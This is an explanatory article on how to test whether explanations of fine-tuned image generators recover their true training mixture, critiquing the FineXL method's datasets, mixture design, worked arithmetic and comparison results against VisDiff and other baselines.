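# Testing whether explanations of personalised models recover the true training mixture

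## What does it mean to recover a personalised model's training mixture?

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a very large, general body of data, called the base model, and training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. When the examples serve a particular taste or purpose, the result is a personalised model. For example, an image generator that draws almost anything from a written request (a prompt) can be fine-tuned to draw everything in watercolour. A language model can be fine-tuned to answer in the manner of one author, or with the habits of one trade. The examples cause these changes, but someone who receives only the finished model doesn't get a list of them.

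Recovering a personalised model's training mixture means working out from the finished model which properties its training examples had, and in what proportions. An explanation of the model is an attempt to do this in words, numbers or both. Testers can check the explanation only if they already know the true mixture.

Personalisation of image generators goes back to *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), which introduced a way to represent a specific concept as a new pseudo-word that users could include in ordinary prompts. *DreamWalk* (2024) describes the method that became most common. A user collects three to five images of an object or a style, pairs them with a text containing a rare token ("a photo of [V] dog"), and adjusts the whole network until it reproduces the images when given that text. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduced the resources this required. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image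 LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper on screening for child sexual abuse material, explains that LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. The update takes up a few megabytes, and people share it as an "adapter" that anyone with the same base model can load.

### Why users want an explanation

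Wang and Gao (2025) report in *Deciphering Personalization* that individuals have uploaded over 80,000 personalised text-to-image models to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They give this figure in a footnote without explaining how they counted, but it is believable. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 image adapters from a single large hosting platform, and KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* mentions over 90,000 text-to-image models of all kinds. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site passed two million public models in 2025 and that users are increasingly making their own fine-tuned models and adapters. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so newcomers can hardly rely on other people's experience with most of them.

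Many users therefore choose a model somebody else has made, and choosing one takes a lot of work. *Content-Based Search for Deep Generative Models* (2022) raised the question of which model to use when there were tens of thousands of fine-tuned models. *DiffAgent* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2024) counted 74,492 models on Civitai, a community site for image generation, and noted that finding a suitable one typically takes many trials. According to *MANTA* (2024), people start with a few popular models, experiment to see what each does with their concept, and then look for adapters to improve the result.

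Documentation would make it unnecessary to recover the training mixture, but it is often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% declared a dataset, and only 211 models had a description that was more than a placeholder. The sample covers models of all kinds, not just image generators, and leaves out the least used, whose documentation is unlikely to be better. Other studies also found gaps. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that, as of March 2025, over 31% of models had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model.

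For image adapters, how much an outsider can find out about the training depends largely on the software the maker used. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of adapters carried a detailed training header, with the optimiser, the learning rate, information about the image set and the frequency of caption words. Another 45% recorded only the base model, a step count and a single trigger word. The caption frequencies come closest to listing the styles in the mixture and their proportions, but they could do so only where the maker had named the styles in the captions.

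Publishers can also use explanations, even when they know exactly what they trained on. Wang and Gao point out that if a fine-tuned model doesn't behave as expected, its publisher could use an explanation of its outputs to correct the training data.

### The vivid and abstract model

Suppose someone fine-tunes an image generator on 200 pictures, 100 of them vivid (strong, saturated colour) and 100 abstract (shapes and planes in place of recognisable things). Wang and Gao use this pair of attributes to show what goes wrong with existing explanations. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, might be asked to summarise the difference between pictures from before and after such fine-tuning, and answer "a modern artistic style". That phrase isn't clearly false, but nobody could rebuild the dataset from it.

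Vividness and abstraction are the two *aspects* here. An aspect is one distinguishable property that training data can add to a model. It can be a style, a feature of a subject, such as a moustache, or, in a language model, a behaviour. "Vivid" and "vibrant" don't name distinguishable properties, so a list with both words counts one aspect twice. The *level* of an aspect is how strongly it is present. When there are several aspects, Wang and Gao set each one's level by its share of the training data, so the level of each aspect here is one half.

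The training data may also include *base data*, which are examples that the base model itself generated. Training on them teaches the model no new aspect. They make up whatever share of the data the aspects do not. The *training mixture* is the full list of shares, which sum to one. In the example, the mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for vivid, abstract and base data, in that order.

Without base data, the mixture could not express weak personalisation. The mixtures (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) have the same ratio of vivid to abstract pictures, and only the last number, the share of base data, shows that the second dataset is more diluted. If the base data were left out, both mixtures would be described as half vivid and half abstract.

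If each aspect may take up none, half or all of the data, six mixtures are possible:

- base data only;
- half vivid and half base data;
- vivid only;
- half abstract and half base data;
- abstract only;
- half vivid and half abstract.

Wang and Gao likewise give six mixtures for two aspects with three levels each. The number grows quickly with finer steps. Shares in tenths would allow 66 mixtures of the same two aspects, and an explanation good enough for a reader to identify the right mixture out of six might not help with 66.

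Asking what mixture a model was trained on is different from asking why it produced a particular output, such as a purple sunset. Wang and Gao contrast their aim with the usual practice in explainable AI, which traces relations between a model's inputs, its outputs and the features it computes in between. A mixture concerns how personalisation changed the model's outputs in general, compared with the base model's over many prompts. A single purple sunset is compatible with all six mixtures, since even the base model may occasionally produce one.

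Recovering the mixture is different from determining whether a given example was in the training data, which privacy researchers call membership inference. Two training sets of 100 vivid and 100 abstract pictures have the same mixture even if they have no pictures in common. Proving that one vivid picture was in a set doesn't establish what share of the set was vivid. Membership would determine the mixture only for someone who had a complete list of candidate pictures and could check every one, and a user browsing adapters has no such list.

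### Aspects, order and amounts

An explanation can describe a mixture correctly at different levels of detail. It may only name the aspects present, as in "vivid and abstract". It may also rank them by strength. In the running example the two aspects are tied, so "mainly vivid, with some abstraction" names both correctly but gets the order wrong. Or it may state amounts. "60% vivid, 40% abstract" names the right aspects and misses each amount by only ten points, but it wrongly ranks vivid above abstract. "Equal parts vivid and abstract" gets both the aspects and the order right, but leaves open whether each makes up half of the mixture or a quarter, with base data making up the rest.

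How much of this information a user needs depends on their goal. Someone who wants only abstract pictures needs just the names of the styles, because seeing "vivid" on the list is enough to rule an adapter out. Someone choosing among five adapters that all combine the two styles needs at least the order of the styles, and probably their amounts. Most explanations in words include only the names. Wang and Gao's method, FineXL, is meant to fill this gap by attaching a numerical score to each aspect it finds.

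Getting the aspects right requires both soundness and completeness. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, took these terms from formal logic and applied them to explanations that software gives its users. Soundness is how true each part of an explanation is of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of that system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). A designer can set the two independently. An explanation based on a simpler model than the one the agent runs on is less sound, and one that covers only part of the agent's reasoning is less complete.

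For the model trained on vivid and abstract pictures, the explanation "vivid" is sound but incomplete, while "vivid, abstract and gloomy" is complete but unsound because the model was trained on no gloomy pictures. A test that checks only soundness or only completeness is easy to game. An explanation can avoid every penalty for omissions by listing every style, and the safest way to avoid penalties for false statements is to give one obvious word. A vague explanation such as "a modern artistic style" is not clearly unsound or incomplete. It is arguably true and arguably covers both aspects, so a lenient judge could pass it on both counts, although it distinguishes the model from very few others.

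Completeness also needs a threshold, because no explanation mentions everything. In practice, a complete explanation is one that leaves out nothing important. When the two aspects each make up half of the mixture, both are clearly important. It would be unclear whether an aspect with a 2% share was important, so whoever designs the test has to set the threshold before looking at the explanations.

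Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness improved people's understanding of a music recommender more than soundness did, but that users lost trust in explanations with very low soundness. With only 17 participants split across four versions of the explanations, the study is too small, and a music recommender too different from an image generator, to decide how a mixture test should weight completeness and soundness.

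### From the mixture to the score

A test of mixture recovery has several steps, each of which can introduce error. Researchers choose a training mixture and fine-tune a base model on it. They then sample pictures from the fine-tuned model, usually alongside pictures from the base model for the same prompts. A method produces an explanation from the pictures, and a scoring rule compares that explanation with the training mixture.

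Training on equal numbers of two kinds of picture need not change the model equally. If the base model already draws vivid pictures readily, 100 more of them may alter it little, while 100 abstract ones may alter it a good deal. The aspects' shares of the outputs, the *effective mixture*, can then differ from the training mixture. An explanation that describes the outputs faithfully would then lose marks for not matching the training mixture.

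Sampling adds noise to estimates of how a personalised model differs from its base model. Wang and Gao measured the cosine distance between an estimate made from a few prompts and one made from a very large number. Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On paintings from the WikiArt collection, the distance was 0.29 with ten prompts and 0.02 with 200. On computer-restyled photographs, where the styles differ mostly in texture, it was only 0.08 with ten prompts. A sample large enough for one kind of style can therefore be far too small for another, and a method working from ten paintings starts with an inaccurate estimate.

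The step being tested is the one from pictures to explanation, where two aspects may be merged into "modern" or one aspect may be listed twice under different names.

Scoring can also go wrong, especially when the explanation is in words and the truth is in numbers. Wang and Gao had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each verbal explanation and assign it numerical levels. They acknowledge that GPT-4o may assign identical or arbitrary values when a text has no word of degree, such as "very" or "slightly", and they take this as a sign that the explanation was too vague to be useful. That seems fair, but an arbitrary value can also be correct by luck. This could easily happen in the running example, because a language model given only two style names may well assign half to each.

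Errors at different steps can cancel too. Training on equal shares of vivid and abstract examples might produce a model whose outputs lean 60 to 40 towards the abstract. A method that overstates vividness by ten points would then report 50 to 50, and would score perfectly on that model despite both errors. Only tests on several models with different known mixtures could reveal such errors.

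## How are models with known training mixtures built?

Wang and Gao take pictures already sorted by style, combine different styles in chosen proportions, and fill any remaining share with base data. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, on this mixture. They adjust only its U-Net, the network that removes the noise. They also personalise two generators of other types, ControlGAN and Anole-7B, but only in one aspect at a time.

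To personalise a model in one aspect, Wang and Gao train on a single style for ten different lengths of time, for example from 20 to 200 steps, without varying the data. They assume that a model takes on more of the style the longer it trains. This seems safe as long as training stops before the model overfits, but it makes mixtures harder to compare. A model trained for 200 steps on half vivid pictures and half base data may end up more vivid than one trained for 20 steps on vivid pictures alone. The shares of each style in two models' training data are therefore comparable only if both models had the same amount of training. Wang and Gao don't report how many pictures or steps went into each mixture.

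### Where the pictures come from

Wang and Gao use three collections. They made the first with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model than the one they personalise. It has 400 images in 15 styles, about 27 per style. Each prompt combines a style description they wrote by hand with an object description from Microsoft COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. One prompt is for "a cartoon style photo" of a man in a red helmet riding a small moped.

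The second collection has 2,500 images in 50 styles. Each image is an ordinary picture rendered in the style of another. Kitov, Abramov and Akhtyrchenko released the original collection with *Style Transfer Dataset* (2024), which describes 10,000 such images with ratings from three annotators. Wang and Gao don't explain how they got from 10,000 images to 2,500. They used BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, to write the text for each image.

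The third collection is WikiArt, with 81,444 images of paintings from 129 artists. Wang and Gao take the 15 artists with the most paintings and treat each artist as one style. The Hugging Face dataset card for a WikiArt collection with the same counts lists "Unknown Artist" as one of the 129 classes. If Wang and Gao used this version and picked the largest classes without checking, one of their 15 styles could combine paintings by many artists.

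Even a named artist is a poor stand-in for a single aspect, because a painter's work usually combines a palette, a way of handling paint and some favourite subjects. If half the training data came from someone who mostly painted harbours in soft light, an explanation that listed "harbours", "soft light" and "loose brushwork" might be entirely right, but the ground truth would contain only one aspect, the artist. The Style Transfer images have less of this problem, because the subject comes from one picture and the style from another.

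In the synthetic set, the true description of every style is known word for word, so Wang and Gao could check the names of aspects separately from their amounts. They had vision-language models propose short descriptions from the pictures, then had a language model use these to pick the true style description from a list. With GPT-4o's descriptions, it picked correctly for all 15 styles when the list had five options and for 14 of the 15 (93.3%) when it had 15. With descriptions from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a smaller model, accuracy was 100% with five options and 66.7% with 15. The same check was not possible for the paintings because there is no agreed phrase that sums up a painter.

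The disadvantage is that the words in the answer key were also used to generate the pictures. An image generator prompted with "cartoon" will tend to draw a typical cartoon, and a vision-language model, which also learned from captioned pictures, will probably call it a cartoon. A real user's style may be much harder to name. Someone might fine-tune a model on their own sketches because no ordinary prompt produces that style. High scores on the synthetic set could therefore overstate how well a method would name the aspects of the models people actually share.

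Wang and Gao also used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to choose FineXL's two encoders, which convert pictures and text into vectors in a common space. They measured how closely the change in a text's vector when a style word was added matched the change in the picture's vector when the same word was added to the prompt, again using object descriptions from COCO. CLIP matched best of the four candidates, with a cosine similarity of 0.72. The similarity was only 0.34 when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the pictures. Wang and Gao take this to mean that the newer model follows its prompts better, which is plausible. But they also chose the encoders partly because they matched the output of the model that generated the synthetic test data.

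I would not give this overlap much weight, because FineXL examines pictures from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, not version 3.5. The older model has to learn the style first, and may learn it imperfectly. The scores are also mixed. FineXL's errors on single aspects were at most half as large on the synthetic set as on the other two, but it identified mixtures of Style Transfer images as often as mixtures of synthetic ones. Neither comparison isolates the naming problem, since the sets also differ in their subjects and in how varied each style is.

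### Why two aspects give six mixtures

Wang and Gao count six combinations of two aspects with three levels each. This fits the six mixtures of vivid, abstract and base pictures listed earlier, with shares of none, half or all. The other three of the nine combinations (half and all, all and half, and all and all) are impossible because their shares add up to more than one.

Wang and Gao give the number of mixtures but not the shares, so the levels of none, half and all are an interpretation. The caption of their diagram supports it by including base data in the mixed training data. Other schemes could also produce six mixtures. For example, if the levels were 0, 1 and 2 and only their ratio mattered, the cases would be neither aspect, either one alone, and the ratios 1:1, 1:2 and 2:1. But then base data could never dilute an aspect, and there would be little reason to include base data in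 the diagram.

The same count works for any number of aspects. Let K be the number of aspects, and let shares come in steps of 1/m, so that m = 2 means halves and m = 4 means quarters. Imagine the data as m equal blocks in a row, with K dividers that split the row into K + 1 parts, one for each aspect and one for base data. Each arrangement of blocks and dividers is one mixture. There are m + K positions, and K of them hold dividers, so the number of mixtures is

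C(m + K, K) = (m + K)! / (m! K!).

For two aspects in halves, there are C(4, 2) = 6 mixtures. If every aspect must be present, each needs at least one block, and a similar argument gives C(m, K) mixtures.

| Aspects | Step size | Possible mixtures | Mixtures with every aspect present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 35 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 126 | 0 |

Each mixture requires its own fine-tuned model. A complete test of one set of five styles, mixed in steps of a quarter, would need 126 models, none of them trained on all five. Covering all 15 synthetic styles would take 136 models in steps of a half and 3,876 in steps of a quarter.

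Wang and Gao probably trained far fewer models. Allowing for rounding, every accuracy they report for the multi-aspect test is a multiple of 1/18. This suggests 18 test cases per dataset, perhaps three pairs of styles with six mixtures each.

Statisticians call this arrangement a simplex-lattice design. A simplex is the set of all lists of shares that sum to one, and for three ingredients it forms a triangle. The lattice is a regular grid of points on it. The statistician Henry Scheffé introduced the design for experiments on blends, along with the polynomial models that *Constructing K-optimal designs for different Scheffé models* (2022) calls by his name. Base data count as an ingredient here, so two aspects make three ingredients. Stat-Ease's *Simplex Lattice Design*, a help page for statistical software, similarly advises that a filler can be an ingredient unless its share stays constant.

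*Simplex-lattice designs*, from the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a worked example with the same six points. Experimenters blended three plastics into yarn and measured how far it stretched. Polyethylene alone gave readings of 11.0 and 12.4, and polystyrene alone gave 8.8 and 10.0. An equal blend of the two gave 15.0, 14.8 and 16.1, so averaging the readings for the pure yarns would have underestimated the blend. Fine-tuning on two styles may also have effects that neither style has alone, so testers can't infer how a mixed model behaves from models of single styles.

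The yarn experimenters also made every blend two or three times, which showed how much the readings varied when the blend stayed the same. Repeated fine-tuning runs would likewise show how much models with identical mixtures vary. If two such models generate noticeably different images, an error in explaining one of them may come from this variation and not from the explanation method. Repeats would also double or triple the number of models to train.

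NIST warns that nearly all the points of a standard simplex lattice lie on the boundary, where at least one ingredient is missing, and recommends adding interior points for anyone interested in blends of all the ingredients. If the six mixtures are the ones described above, they all lie on the boundary. One contains both aspects but no base data, four contain a single aspect, either pure or diluted with base data, and the last contains only base data. The multi-aspect test therefore includes only one mixture in which a method must separate two aspects, and none in which both aspects are weak. A mixture of one quarter vivid pictures, one quarter abstract pictures and half base data would test the weak case, but the lattice includes it only if the steps are quarters or finer.

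### Random mixtures and published recipes

When a full lattice needs too many models, testers can draw mixtures at random. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small language models on 40 random mixtures for each of four datasets. Random shares are hardly ever exactly zero or one half, so the models cover the interior of the simplex as well as its edges. However, an explanation can no longer pick the right mixture from a short list of candidates, so scores have to measure its distance from the truth. *WARP* also included no base data, so none of its mixtures represents weak personalisation.

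Another option is to use models whose makers have published what they trained on. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the documented training mixtures of eight open language models as ground truth, because they consider synthetic mixtures a poor guide to large-scale training. Real mixtures are more realistic, but a tester can't change the share of one data source and check whether the explanation changes to match. This option is also rarely available for personalised image generators, because few of their makers document the training data, and an unverified model card would be weak ground truth.

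### Picture sets that need no training

A tester can also leave out the model, put together two sets of pictures with a known difference, and use a method to describe the difference. This tests only the step from pictures to explanation, but it takes few resources. The tester also knows exactly how common the difference is in the pictures, whereas with a fine-tuned model the tester knows only how common it was in the training data.

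Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built VisDiffBench in this way. It has 187 pairs of picture sets from three sources:

- Fourteen pairs come from ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings, sketches and other renditions of everyday objects. One set has 500 pictures of one kind, and the other has 500 ordinary pictures of the same classes of object.
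- Twenty-three pairs come from ImageNet*, which contains synthetic variations of ordinary pictures, such as the same kinds of objects at dusk.
- For the remaining 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences, and Dunlap and colleagues collected the top 100 Bing image results for each sentence.

The last group has three levels of difficulty. An easy pair contrasts dogs and cats playing in a park, while a hard one contrasts people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. The first two sources are closer to personalisation by style. Dunlap and colleagues' method, VisDiff, which Wang and Gao later used for comparison, gave a correct description as its first answer for 78% of the pairs from those two sources and 61% of the hard pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

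Dunlap and colleagues make the differences between the two sets less clear-cut by swapping some of the pictures. They call the remaining degree of separation *purity*. At 100% purity they swap nothing, and at 0% they swap half of each set, which gives both sets the same composition. If the scale is linear, 40% purity means swapping 30 of every 100 pictures in each set, so that the target pictures make up 70% of one set and 30% of the other. Purity is then the difference between the two percentages.

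On the 50 hard pairs, VisDiff's first answer was correct 63% of the time at full purity, 49% at 40% purity, and close to 0% at zero purity. Accuracy therefore declined fairly gently until the difference had nearly gone. Partial purity corresponds to a quite likely case with personalised models, where the base model already draws some vivid pictures and fine-tuning makes them more frequent.

Dilution with base data, by contrast, leaves the base model's pictures unchanged and makes the new aspect rare among the personalised model's pictures. The closest equivalent is in AD-Diff Bench, built for road scenes by Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, 2026). In two of its three parts, each picture is cropped from a driving dataset around one object, such as a car or a pedestrian.

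The first part has 180 pairs from web searches, which Truetsch and colleagues checked by hand for pairs that didn't show the intended difference or prominently showed another one. The second has 60 pairs, sorted by the driving datasets' existing labels. The third has 80 pairs, each comparing the 100 patches that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matched best to a keyword with a random sample of the same kind of object. These 80 pairs share a weakness with Wang and Gao's synthetic pictures. A matching model selected the images for how well they fit a word, and the methods under test rank their answers with another model of the same type, so the keyword may have an advantage in that ranking.

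Truetsch and colleagues add unrelated pictures to both sets of a pair. They define *concentration* as c = n_S / (n_S + n_D), where n_S is the number of original pictures in a set and n_D is the number of added ones. Some pairs get their added pictures from the reference set itself. These pairs are very close to a personalised model with one aspect and base data, where a concentration of 0.25 corresponds to a quarter of the aspect and three quarters of base data.

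For 39 of the label-sorted pairs, there were enough extra pictures to test concentrations below 0.001. Accuracy stayed stable down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then fell rapidly, and no method worked reliably at very low concentrations. In Wang and Gao's six mixtures, every aspect that is present has a share of at least one half. If describing styles is like describing road users, their test leaves out the shares at which the task becomes difficult. The comparison is loose, since an aspect that makes up half the training data may not appear in half the generated pictures, but it is a good reason to include shares of a quarter or less.

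Part of the fall in accuracy comes from sampling. In Truetsch and colleagues' main approach, a vision-language model takes 20 pictures from each set, suggests differences, and repeats this twice with new samples. A second model then checks the suggestions against all the pictures. If the target pictures make up 1% of a large set, there is about a 55% chance that none of them is among the 60 sampled from that set, and the second model can't rank a difference that the first didn't suggest. At 10%, the sample would include about six target pictures, so a failure would mean that the first model received relevant pictures but described something else.

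How rare a difference has to be before it can be ignored depends on the use. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset are ambulances, a concentration of about 0.00005, and that a self-driving car still has to recognise them. Someone choosing an art style could ignore an aspect that rare.

They also found a false positive that matters for testing personalised models. A simpler approach, in which one model is given 100 pictures from each set and does the whole task in a single step, still named the original difference in 35% of cases at zero purity, where the sets no longer differed. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the model detected two distinct groups of pictures within the shuffled sets and described those. A method could make the same mistake with a personalised model by reporting a style that the base model already draws just as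 often. The mixture with only base data, one of the six, can expose this error because a correct explanation of the model trained on it would report no new aspect.

Neither benchmark mixes two known differences in varying proportions, although this would be easy to do. A tester could combine vivid, abstract and base pictures in any proportions, including the weak two-aspect mixtures missing from Wang and Gao's test, and give them directly to the method. Each picture in such a set would be wholly vivid, wholly abstract or neither. But a model fine-tuned on the same pictures might make every picture slightly vivid and slightly abstract, and a method that can sort separate pictures into two styles may not recognise those styles when blended.

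## How accurately did explanations identify the mixture in the published test?

FineXL's explanations identified the right training mixture for roughly nine in ten of the two-style models in Wang and Gao's test, more often than any of the five methods they compared it with. How much that lead means depends on how FineXL calculates its numbers and on how many models were compared, which was probably few.

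### How FineXL turns pictures into amounts

FineXL starts from pairs of pictures. The base model and the personalised model draw the same prompt from the same random noise, so the two pictures should differ mainly because of the fine-tuning. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and FineXL subtracts the base picture's vector from the personalised one's. It then averages the differences over n prompts t₁ to tₙ:

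V = (1/n) Σ [E_img(personalised picture for tᵢ) − E_img(base picture for tᵢ)].

The direction of V reflects what kind of change the fine-tuning made, and its length reflects how large the change was.

FineXL next finds words for V. It shows GPT-4o a pair of pictures and asks for a list of single adjectives or simple phrases describing the style that is more characteristic of the first than of the second. It repeats this with other pairs and pools the answers. Wang and Gao call the entries low-level concepts. Their examples for the synthetic set include "dreamy feel", "bright colors" and "curved lines".

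Each concept C then needs a vector in the same space as V. CLIP's text encoder supplies it. FineXL encodes every prompt once as it stands and once with the concept added, and takes the average difference:

f(C) = (1/n) Σ [E_text(tᵢ with C added) − E_text(tᵢ)].

The pooled list will usually contain near-synonyms. FineXL therefore goes through the concepts one by one, adds up each one's cosine similarity to those it has already kept, and drops the concept if the total is above a threshold. Finally, it looks for the coefficients w₁ to w_N that bring a weighted sum of the remaining concept vectors as close as possible to V:

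V ≈ w₁ f(C₁) + w₂ f(C₂) + … + w_N f(C_N).

These coefficients are the scores FineXL gives its concepts. It adds concepts until the residual, the part of V that the sum does not reproduce, is less than a fifth of the length of V. This took 33 concepts on the synthetic set.

The last step assumes that the vector for a combination of styles is a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual styles. Wang and Gao tested this with text alone, by comparing the vector for a combined description such as "vibrant and abstract" with the best weighted sum of the vectors for its two parts. With CLIP, the cosine similarity was 0.79. For a best fit, the square of the cosine is the fraction of the combined vector's squared length that the sum accounts for, so the sum accounted for about 62% and missed over a third. Other concepts on the list can account for some of the remainder, but they then receive scores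 even though they match no separate aspect of the training data.

### A worked example in two dimensions

CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose three prompts give the picture differences (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Their average is V = (0.6, 0.4). GPT-4o proposes three concepts, in this order:

- "vivid", with the text vector (1, 0);
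- "vibrant", with (0.96, 0.28);
- "abstract", with (0.2, 0.8).

Let the threshold for overlap be 0.6. "Vivid" comes first, so FineXL keeps it. "Vibrant" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "vivid" and drops out. "Abstract" has a similarity of 0.24 and stays. The coefficients must then satisfy

w₁ + 0.2 w₂ = 0.6 and 0.8 w₂ = 0.4,

which gives w₂ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5. This is the correct answer for a model trained on half vivid and half abstract pictures.

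If a model were trained on a quarter of each style and half base data, and its pictures moved exactly half as far from the base model's, V would be (0.3, 0.2) and both coefficients would be 0.25. Their sum would fall short of 1 by the share of base data. But this only works if a model trained on vivid pictures alone gets a coefficient of exactly 1 for "vivid", which the method doesn't guarantee. The intended scale is also a little unclear, because the printed algorithm averages V over the prompts but only sums f(C), which would make every coefficient n times too small. Wang and Gao's published coefficients are mostly between 0 and 1, so they probably averaged or rescaled both.

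The order of the list matters too. If GPT-4o had named "vibrant" first, FineXL would have kept it and dropped "vivid". "Abstract" would still have stayed, because its similarity with "vibrant" is 0.50, and the coefficients would have been 0.56 for "vibrant" and 0.30 for "abstract". Swapping one word for a near-synonym would therefore have reduced the abstract share from a half to less than a third. Both solutions reproduce V exactly, so the residual can't be used to tell which is better.

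The overlap rule, at least as printed, also adds signed similarities, so a negative one can cancel a positive one. If the list already contains "vivid" and "faded", and their vectors point in roughly opposite directions, "vibrant" could overlap heavily with "vivid" and still pass. This may be rare in practice, since Wang and Gao found a cosine similarity of only 0.03 between different concepts' vectors when they checked CLIP.

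### The five methods for comparison

Wang and Gao compared FineXL with these methods:

- The *naive method* asks GPT-4o to summarise the difference as a list of aspects with scores.
- *Diff Caption* is a trained system that describes the difference between two pictures.
- *Chg2Cap*, which Chang and Ghamisi (2023), in *Changes to Captions*, introduced, describes what has changed between two remote-sensing images of the same place.
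- *GSCLIP*, which Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, presented, generates explanations of how two sets of pictures differ and selects the most suitable, without any training.
- *VisDiff*, from Dunlap and colleagues, has GPT-4 compare captions of 20 pictures from each set, repeats this with new samples, and uses CLIP to rank the suggested differences across all the pictures.

The useful comparisons are with VisDiff, GSCLIP and the naive method. Diff Caption and Chg2Cap are weak baselines because they compare only one pair of pictures and can't tell a general change of style from an accident of one prompt. Chang and Ghamisi also designed Chg2Cap for land planning, not painting. The baseline answers that Wang and Gao print for a style comparison include "No difference" and "some trees have been removed and a road appears at the top".

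VisDiff may have been at a disadvantage, because it already produces numbers. For each phrase, Dunlap and colleagues measure how well every picture fits it and compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random picture from the first set fits the phrase better than a random picture from the second. It is 0.5 if the phrase doesn't separate the sets at all and 1 if it separates them completely. They also discard phrases that show no statistically significant difference between the sets.

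Under a simple assumption, one can turn this score into a share. Suppose a fraction p of a personalised model's pictures are vivid and always fit the word "vivid" better than the base model's pictures do, while the rest fit it no better or worse than the base model's. Then

AUROC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

so a score of 0.75 means that half the pictures are vivid, and 0.625 means a quarter. Real pictures wouldn't separate so neatly. Still, it would have been a more direct way to get amounts out of VisDiff than the one Wang and Gao describe, which was to have GPT-4o infer numbers from the text of the explanations. They don't mention VisDiff's own scores. Part of FineXL's lead over VisDiff may therefore come from this conversion, and not from a better analysis of the pictures.

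### Results for two styles at once

For the multi-aspect test, Wang and Gao report exact-mixture accuracy, the share of test models for which an explanation identifies the exact training mixture among the possible ones.

| Method | Synthetic | Style Transfer | WikiArt | Correct out of 54 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 94.4% | 94.4% | 88.8% | 50 |
| VisDiff | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 45 |
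| GSCLIP | 77.8% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 42 |
| Naive method | 72.2% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 36 |
| Diff Caption | 55.6% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 25 |
| Chg2Cap | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 25 |

The last column is an inference that assumes 18 models per dataset, as the accuracies suggest. A total of 36 would also fit all these percentages, but then about half of the counts out of 36 should be odd, and none is.

It is also unclear which mixtures the 18 models had. Levels of none, half and all for each style would explain the six mixtures in Wang and Gao's text. But the labels in their diagram give shares of 25% and 50% for each style, and the diagram has nine points, from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where (1, 1) is a quarter of each style and half base data. Levels of none, a quarter and a half allow all nine combinations, because the two shares never add up to more than one. The text and the diagram would agree if Wang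 and Gao counted two mixtures as one whenever swapping the styles turns one into the other. This would merge three pairs of points, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), and leave six mixtures. The 18 models could be three pairs of styles with six mixtures each, or two pairs with nine each.

The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with chance. A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time with six equally common mixtures and 11.1% with nine, and every method beat both rates. The lowest score was Diff Caption's 38.9% on the Style Transfer set, or 7 correct out of 18. Someone guessing among six mixtures would do at least that well about 2% of the time.

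However, the scores of the two weakest methods are suspiciously high. It's hard to see how a system that writes about missing trees, or finds no difference, could lead to the right mixture in 25 of 54 cases when guessing would give about nine. "No difference" is correct for a model trained only on base data, but that is only one of the six or nine mixtures. Perhaps the remaining answers were better than the printed examples. Or perhaps the procedure for matching explanations to mixtures made some choices easier, for example by letting GPT-4o compare the explanations of several models and assign mixtures by elimination. Wang and Gao don't give enough detail to tell. If the procedure did help the weakest methods, it may have helped the others too, and a score of 80% or 90% would then overstate what a reader could learn from one explanation.

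The discrepancy matters more for judging how hard the test was. If the levels were none, half and all, only one mixture in six contained both styles. A method that got every such model wrong and all the others right would score 83.3%, which is VisDiff's result on WikiArt. FineXL made four errors, so it was right about at least five of the nine models with both styles, which is weak evidence that it can separate them. If the diagram is right and there were nine mixtures, four of them contained both styles, including the weak mixture of a quarter each. FineXL must then have been right about at least 20 of 24 such models, which would be much stronger evidence. A list of which models each method got wrong would settle the question.

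### How certain is FineXL's lead?

With 18 models per dataset, one model changes the accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. On the synthetic set, FineXL gave 17 correct answers out of 18, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard estimate of a proportion's uncertainty in a small sample) of about 74% to 99%. VisDiff gave 14 out of 18, with an interval of about 55% to 91%, which overlaps widely with FineXL's.

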